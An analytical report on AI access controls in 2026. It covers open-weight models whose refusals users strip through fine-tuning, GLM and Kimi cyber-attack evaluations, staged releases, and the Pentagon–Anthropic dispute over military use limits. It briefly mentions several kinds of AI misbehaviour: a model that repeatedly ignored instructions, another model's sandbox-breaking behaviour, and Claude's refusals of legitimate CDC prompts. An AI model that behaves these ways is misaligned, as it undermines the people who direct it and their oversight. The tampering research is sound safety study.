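The Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 for users worldwide in one evening by sending Anthropic a letter. It could do this because Fable 5 was a hosted model. By contrast, Anthropic's account bans against spies and copiers had taken days or months and had reached only the accounts it could identify.

The order also gave the government influence over the version of the model that returned. Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of these measures built on cooperation that had begun almost two years earlier.

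But if Anthropic's tests are right, the ability that had caused the alarm stayed available. Opus 4.8 remained on sale throughout. The government could have sent similar letters about other American models, though it reportedly had no plans to. A letter could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, because a Chinese company develops it and anyone may keep a copy of the weights. If Sacks was right that the bypass unlocked something much more dangerous, the order removed an ability that the public could not easily get elsewhere, but only until another developer released a comparable model.

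The shutdown may also have made future orders less effective. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be difficult to repair. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to consider open-weight models. These sales pitches don't show how many customers switched, but a letter like the one Anthropic received could not cut off access for any who now run a model themselves.

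## Open-weight models: limits that users can remove

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5. The developer can write terms of use and train the model to refuse some requests, but once it has published the weights, it relies on users to leave those safeguards in place.

### Why the limits need the user's consent

Some developers publish filters for others to run. Mistral, a French AI company, has released a small classifier called Shieldstral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot has good reason to run such a filter, but someone who wants forbidden help can leave it off.

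A model acquires most of its knowledge early in training and usually learns to refuse requests only afterwards, so users can weaken or remove its refusals with more training and leave most of its knowledge intact. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that no model's safeguards would survive enough additional training, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

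The developer also can't withdraw a flawed model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for users of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but each user would decide whether to switch.

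Licence terms are hard to enforce on private copies. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

Many people have already removed safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered versions of advanced models, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Most of these may do little harm, since a novelist or a security tester may want a model that refuses less. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

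### Twenty-one models in the Waterloo study

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, measured how well refusals survive tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal calculations. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Some of the tampering imitated a malicious user, and some imitated a business innocently adapting a model to its own work. For each combination of model and tampering, software tried 40 settings, and the researchers kept the one that made the model most harmful.

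An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition excluded models too damaged to be of much use. When the researchers tried to make one model as harmful as possible without regard for its other abilities, its accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

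All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness after the most effective tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Even adapting models for innocent purposes made them more willing to answer harmful requests, so a well-meaning company can weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models it covers as among the most popular open-weight models, which makes the sample sound stronger than it was. All of them had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. Some were base models, which have had little training to refuse harmful requests, and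 one ordinary model scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and got scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so their larger size did not protect them. Modifying a much larger model takes more computing power, which would stop some people but probably not a company or a state.

The judge rated how convincing an answer was, not whether it would work, so a high score does not prove that a tampered model is dangerous. A small model may give confident but useless advice. The study is strong evidence that users can remove refusals, but it does not show how much harm a particular model could do without them.

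### GLM-5.2, a model with few refusals to remove

A user may not need to tamper with a model if its developer set few limits. The non-profit SaferAI gave offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch.

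SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. Opus never completed the cyber benchmark, so that test can't be used to compare its cyber abilities with GLM-5.2's.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached broadly similar findings about the safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. SaferAI found that it blocked none, a difference that may be due to the questions each used. GLM-5.2 also appeared harder to jailbreak through prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. This resistance matters mainly for Z.ai's own service, since users can remove the safeguards from a private copy.

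Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Such a framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do about them. Better safeguards would have been easy to remove, but they would still have covered people who use the hosted version and people who never try to change the model.

### How far open-weight models lag

Controls on hosted models still delay access to dangerous abilities if the best hosted models can do things that no open-weight model can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025.

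AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a technically minded beginner could solve to what would suit an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

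The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In the range that AISI describes in most detail, an attack on a company has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber even when it was new. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek lagged on long attacks.

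Other measurements of the gap vary with the date and the skill tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber, a gap of four months, but matched GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in their own cyber benchmarks. A benchmark that is fairly easy for both models will show little difference between them, so AISI's range is a better guide to whether a model can complete an attack.

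AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other fields, such as biology. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than it measured. Distillation may have helped the developers of these models keep up. If so, better protection against copying could lengthen the delay.

### An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview

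Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of comparable ability should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. If the lag is six to ten months, as it was in 2025, one should appear between early October 2026 and early February 2027. As of late November, the first period has ended and the second is still under way.

AISI's 32-step attack gives the clearest comparison. The score for Opus 4.6 and the first score for Mythos Preview come from AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises AISI's April tests. The Kimi K3 result comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

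| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Most capable US models tested by July 2026 | – | Closed | 28.5 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a little over three months after Mythos Preview but had not caught up with it. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so it fits AISI's estimate. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against three in ten for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce that difference in so few attempts, so the average number of steps is better evidence. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

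GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate. Z.ai announced it in August and published the weights after two weeks of safety testing, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and came third, behind both, on a test of writing exploits. Z.ai ran both tests itself. The public version of Fable 5 passes many cyber requests to a weaker model, so the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability unless Z.ai had access without those safeguards.

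In independent tests, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find and exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser that would let a hostile website take files from a visitor's computer.

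An open-weight model has probably reached Mythos Preview's level on some tasks, but nobody has shown that one has reached it on all of them. Lambert, who writes about open models, believes GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview set, and he may be right about finding flaws and writing some exploits. No published test appears to have compared the two models on the same long attack under the same conditions, and Irregular's result suggests that GLM-5.3 still struggles with many long attacks.

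Even if the timing fits, that could be luck. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The range is also easier to attack than a real network, because no staff defend it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its builders deliberately included a route through it.

Later open-weight models are also close to the restricted ones in some tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only through its Daybreak programme. In tests that involved breaking into simulated company networks, OpenAI's model completed about 81% of the goals and DeepSeek's 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, which required moving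 from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so a user could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol.

The restricted models available to some defenders have also improved. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and an engineer at Mozilla said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's bug-discovery figures, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Approved organisations can therefore look for flaws with better tools than attackers who depend on open weights.

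### The case for publishing weights

Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and a company that offers only hosted access can refuse them access or change the model during a study. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could examine the safety of a system close to the leading ones. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but uses them in some of its own safety research. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on the Waterloo study, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" despite her results.

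Businesses and public bodies have practical reasons to prefer open-weight models. They can keep confidential data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. They also often pay less. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Competition at these prices also limits how much closed developers can charge.

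Dependence on a few firms worries some governments more than the price. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent computing power, in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI uses. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of these chips, and China about 15%. A country without such clusters cannot train a leading model, but it can download one and adapt it to its own language and institutions. The June order, which cut off Fable 5 for users worldwide, showed that dependence on foreign firms is a real risk.

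Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. People who lose access to an approved model may turn to unofficial tools, foreign services or smuggled chips, and then nobody can audit what they do. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools, and a case in which American prosecutors accused a smuggling network of moving at least $160 million worth of restricted chips.

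These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions do more harm than good. Some people give up when a tool becomes hard to get, and neither figure includes them. The survey also covered public AI tools in general, many of them hosted, so it is weak evidence about open weights. Gomes limits his claim to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative, which makes it more plausible. A hospital with affordable access to a monitored model has less reason to look for an unmonitored one.

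Defenders of openness most often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, concludes that closed models are not inherently safer. The attack does show that a developer can keep its weights secret and still lose control of what its models do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

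### The argument from irreversible release

Opponents of open release can accept all of these benefits and still point out that publication can be delayed but not undone. Suppose a company misjudges a model and discovers after a month that it is dangerous. If the company hosts the model, it can withdraw it, and attackers will have had access for a month. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using the model for as long as it is useful to them, perhaps two years. The same mistake then exposes people to the danger for 24 times as long. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

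Tests before release may miss a danger, which strengthens the argument. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also doubts that wide access will help defenders as much as attackers, at least in cybersecurity, because a defender has to deal with every usable flaw and an attacker needs to find only one.

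A developer can argue that withholding its model achieves little if people can already download one almost as good. This is often true of a single release, and OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, compared it with other available models and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous. Özcan and colleagues object that each release can raise the baseline for the next comparison. If five developers in a row each publish a model that is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one available, each can call its own contribution small, even though together they have made the best available model 61% more useful to attackers.

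Lambert offers the most direct challenge, writing in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of serious damage. He expected more attacks but no sudden change in their scale.

Later in October, so many companies and researchers disclosed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it, and he admitted that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of repairs across the industry.

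These events don't clearly support either side. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and defenders using closed models find many flaws too. OpenAI, for instance, prepared patches for 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel in a project that The Vanguard USA reports cost $1.2 million. A quiet month after a release is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Lambert's argument weighs against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but less against the claim that open release makes attacks somewhat more common for years, which he largely accepts.

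### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a model never learns how to make a dangerous pathogen, a user who strips out its refusals gains little. Developers can try to prevent a model from learning this by filtering documents on such subjects out of its training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in several studies. One filter took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. Bengio and colleagues judge this approach more robust than attempts to remove knowledge after training.

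Filtering has had mixed results, however. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and the cheap filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole technical field, and to work poorly for narrow scientific topics or simple behaviour such as offensive language. A developer also may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

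Hacking skills are especially hard to filter out because, as with Mythos Preview, developers cannot easily separate them from the programming ability customers pay for. So filtering may protect best against biological misuse and least against the cyberattacks on which AISI measured the lag.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to undo. Some methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it, and others try to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues found that users could reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

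The Waterloo study tested seven published defences on three models with about 8 billion parameters. None withstood strong tampering while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven changed the average harmfulness score by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR, the best of the other three, lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a finished model that TAR's inventors had published. It resisted the worst tampering somewhat better than the original model, but few customers would accept its accuracy on the knowledge test, which was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

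The defences did better against weak tampering. With carefully chosen settings, one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. It could stop a careless or impatient user and prevent some accidental damage to the safeguards. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which everyone else can then download without any skill.

### Releasing weights in stages

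Some developers offer a model as a hosted service first, watch how people use it and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, partly because of its cyber abilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model and then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic have no end date for the restrictions on their strongest cyber models.

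A two-week delay is long enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but hardly long enough to repair the software it could attack. The members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing had a months-long head start and still found flaws faster than they could fix them. A longer delay would help more, but it would also put the developer at a greater disadvantage if a rival published first.

Kimi K3's release shows another weakness. A staged release stops a dangerous model only if someone is willing and able to cancel the last stage. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first assessment on 23 July, so two governments had tested the model before the planned date. They reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive operations. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot still published the weights.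 The company may have reasoned that its model was well behind the leading American ones.

Özcan and colleagues propose that more capable models meet stricter safety conditions before release, and that developers give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. No common standard for this exists. OpenAI ran extra tests before it published gpt-oss, but within weeks of its publication DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability and presented no comparable evaluations. Developers would also have to rely on every verified user to keep the weights secret, and a leak could not be undone.

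### Duties for the sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, especially Hugging Face, which by 2025 held more than two million public models. Gomes proposes legal liability for platforms as one safeguard. A site could, for example, be required to remove models altered to eliminate refusals. This would make them harder for casual users to find, but it would not affect copies people already have, and new ones could be shared through other sites or directly. There is little evidence yet of how well such a duty would work. A strict one could also drive away researchers who publish altered models to study them.

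Safeguards may work better when applied by companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has, so most people who want to use the model will have to rent access. A company that rents it out can check identities, filter requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can.

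Moonshot already has some influence over these companies. Its licence requires larger businesses that offer Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot could use those agreements to demand safeguards. But the licence exempts internal use, so a company with enough hardware can run the model for its own staff without signing anything. Smaller models run on ordinary computers and need no host. As these models become more capable, hosts will control less of what people do with open-weight models.

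## The Pentagon dispute: a government rejects a developer's limits

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense openly told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. When the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business. Other users who want forbidden help from a hosted model usually have to deceive its developer, while people who run an open-weight model can ignore the developer.

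### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare means using weapons that kill without a person deciding to fire.

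At first these limits caused no trouble. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's new AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Department contract for AI services.

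Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department, and he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security and keeping it out of government work, or to treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

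Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March to justify the designation, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

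### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic could put its limits in a contract, but it could not check whether the Department kept to them. It cannot see what the Department types into Claude. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. In June an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such use would not have crossed either of Anthropic's limits.

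A contract still restrains a customer that intends to honour it. The Department could have signed Anthropic's terms and secretly broken them, but it spent months trying to remove them, which suggests it expected them to limit what it could do. Its lawyers and contractors would have read the terms, and an employee who knew of a violation could have reported it.

Anthropic also trains Claude before delivering it, and any refusals it trains in remain when the model runs on someone else's computers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

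But training is poorly suited to enforcing the two limits in dispute, because they depend on the user's purpose. A request to match names across two databases could come from a hospital removing duplicate records or from an office compiling files on millions of Americans.

Finally, a developer can refuse to supply its product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another company. But refusal mainly affects future versions, because Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model that already runs on the Department's systems. It can't ban the Department's accounts as it banned those of the hackers who used Claude Code. Anthropic can withhold even a new version only if the government lets it. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply its product, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

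### Two laws, two courts and four rulings

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic challenged the measures on 9 March in a federal district court in San Francisco and in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit).

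| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Ruled that all three measures were unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one |

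In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Michael's memo helped the company's case because it gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps and that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

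The government's security argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After the company submitted evidence that it had no such access, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Anthropic could in principle do this, since it trains every version. But the Department tests each version before using it, and the government never explained why those tests would not be enough.

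The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable and that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA did require malice.

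Lin's ruling makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. She noted that the refusals at the CDC involved the commercial model and that Anthropic resolved them. She also described what seems to be the same dispute over an operation. An unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

The appeals court's reading of the law is easier to defend than its evidence. A supplier with good intentions can still be unreliable, and the Department has good reason to care whether a tool will work in combat. But at the hearing in May, two judges also emphasized AI's unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect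 than other AI models, so unpredictability can't explain why the Department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors.

Lin's ruling did not cancel the FASCSA designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because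 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

In September the Department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and had removed them from Maven, which the software company Palantir built and the military uses in targeting. An internal order in early March had given its offices 180 days to do this. In a television interview on 20 November, Michael left open whether the Pentagon used Claude for some purposes. Asked whether it used Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and also excluded supply chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

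### The case for leaving the decision to government

The Department's best argument is about democracy. Voters elect a president and a Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts interpret them. If a company may forbid lawful military uses because it disagrees with the law, executives like Amodei, whom the public did not elect and cannot vote out, gain some control over national defence. Another company might use the same power for much worse reasons, such as protecting its business in another country.

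A supplier's limits can also cause practical problems in combat. Suppose a warship uses an AI system to shoot down incoming drones faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The drones have no crew, so this may not count as "lethal" autonomous warfare, but a drone's wreckage could fall on a fishing boat. A commander should not have to work out what a supplier's contract means during the attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed allowing exceptions if the Department called the company in real time. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but it would have involved the company in an urgent military decision.

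Thayer (2026) makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

These are good reasons for the Department to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's announcement did. Some of the Department's public claims also went further than the record supports. Michael said in November that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. By the time the talks collapsed, the company had agreed to give up most of its restrictions and insisted on keeping two.

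### The case for keeping the two limits

Anthropic argued that surveillance law was designed for a world without capable AI. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

A rough calculation with invented figures shows what he may have in mind. Suppose an agency lawfully holds scattered records on 330 million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to combine one person's records into a profile. A thousand analysts working 2,000 hours a year would need 165 years to cover everyone. If an AI model needs a minute per person and the agency runs 10,000 copies continuously, it finishes in about 23 days. The cost of labour once protected people's privacy even without legislation. An agency could now build these profiles without breaking a law that was adequate when the work took decades.

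Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. A manufacturer that says its product is unfit for a purpose is usually giving useful information, and few people would call it a veto if a tyre company refused to certify its tyres for aircraft.

This argument could stop applying, however, if a later model is reliable enough. It also leaves open who should judge reliability. Anthropic knows more about how it trained Claude, while the Department knows more about its own operations and runs its own tests. The argument about outdated law applies for longer but is harder to limit, since almost any company could claim that the law hasn't kept up with its product.

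The Department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little practical effect. But that intention could change under a new secretary or in a new war, when a contract term would still apply.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". Jessica Tillipman, a more independent observer who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, wrote that the part of the contract OpenAI published gives the company no "free-standing right to prohibit otherwise-lawful government use".

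The published text bars the Department from using OpenAI's technology to break existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department already has to follow those laws, so this restriction adds much less than Anthropic's limits would have. It could still have some value if it locks in the rules as they stood in early 2026, because the Department could not then avoid the restriction by loosening its own policies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement.

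Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and the Department also contracted xAI for Grok. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" term in all such contracts, so both companies have presumably accepted it unless the Department made an exception. Hegseth told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of their employees shared those concerns, and OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

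### How easily the Department could switch

The Department almost immediately found suppliers willing to accept its terms, but replacing Claude took longer. According to Freedom Bunker, the phase-out lasted about six months, and the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A government version of Grok also ran in Maven during that war. The Department's chief AI officer said in a court filing that Maven supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, though this figure doesn't measure any one model's contribution.

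Switching is harder when one company's model can do something the others can't. In April, while the FASCSA designation was in force and the government was excluding Anthropic from military contracts, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying the company's most capable model, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

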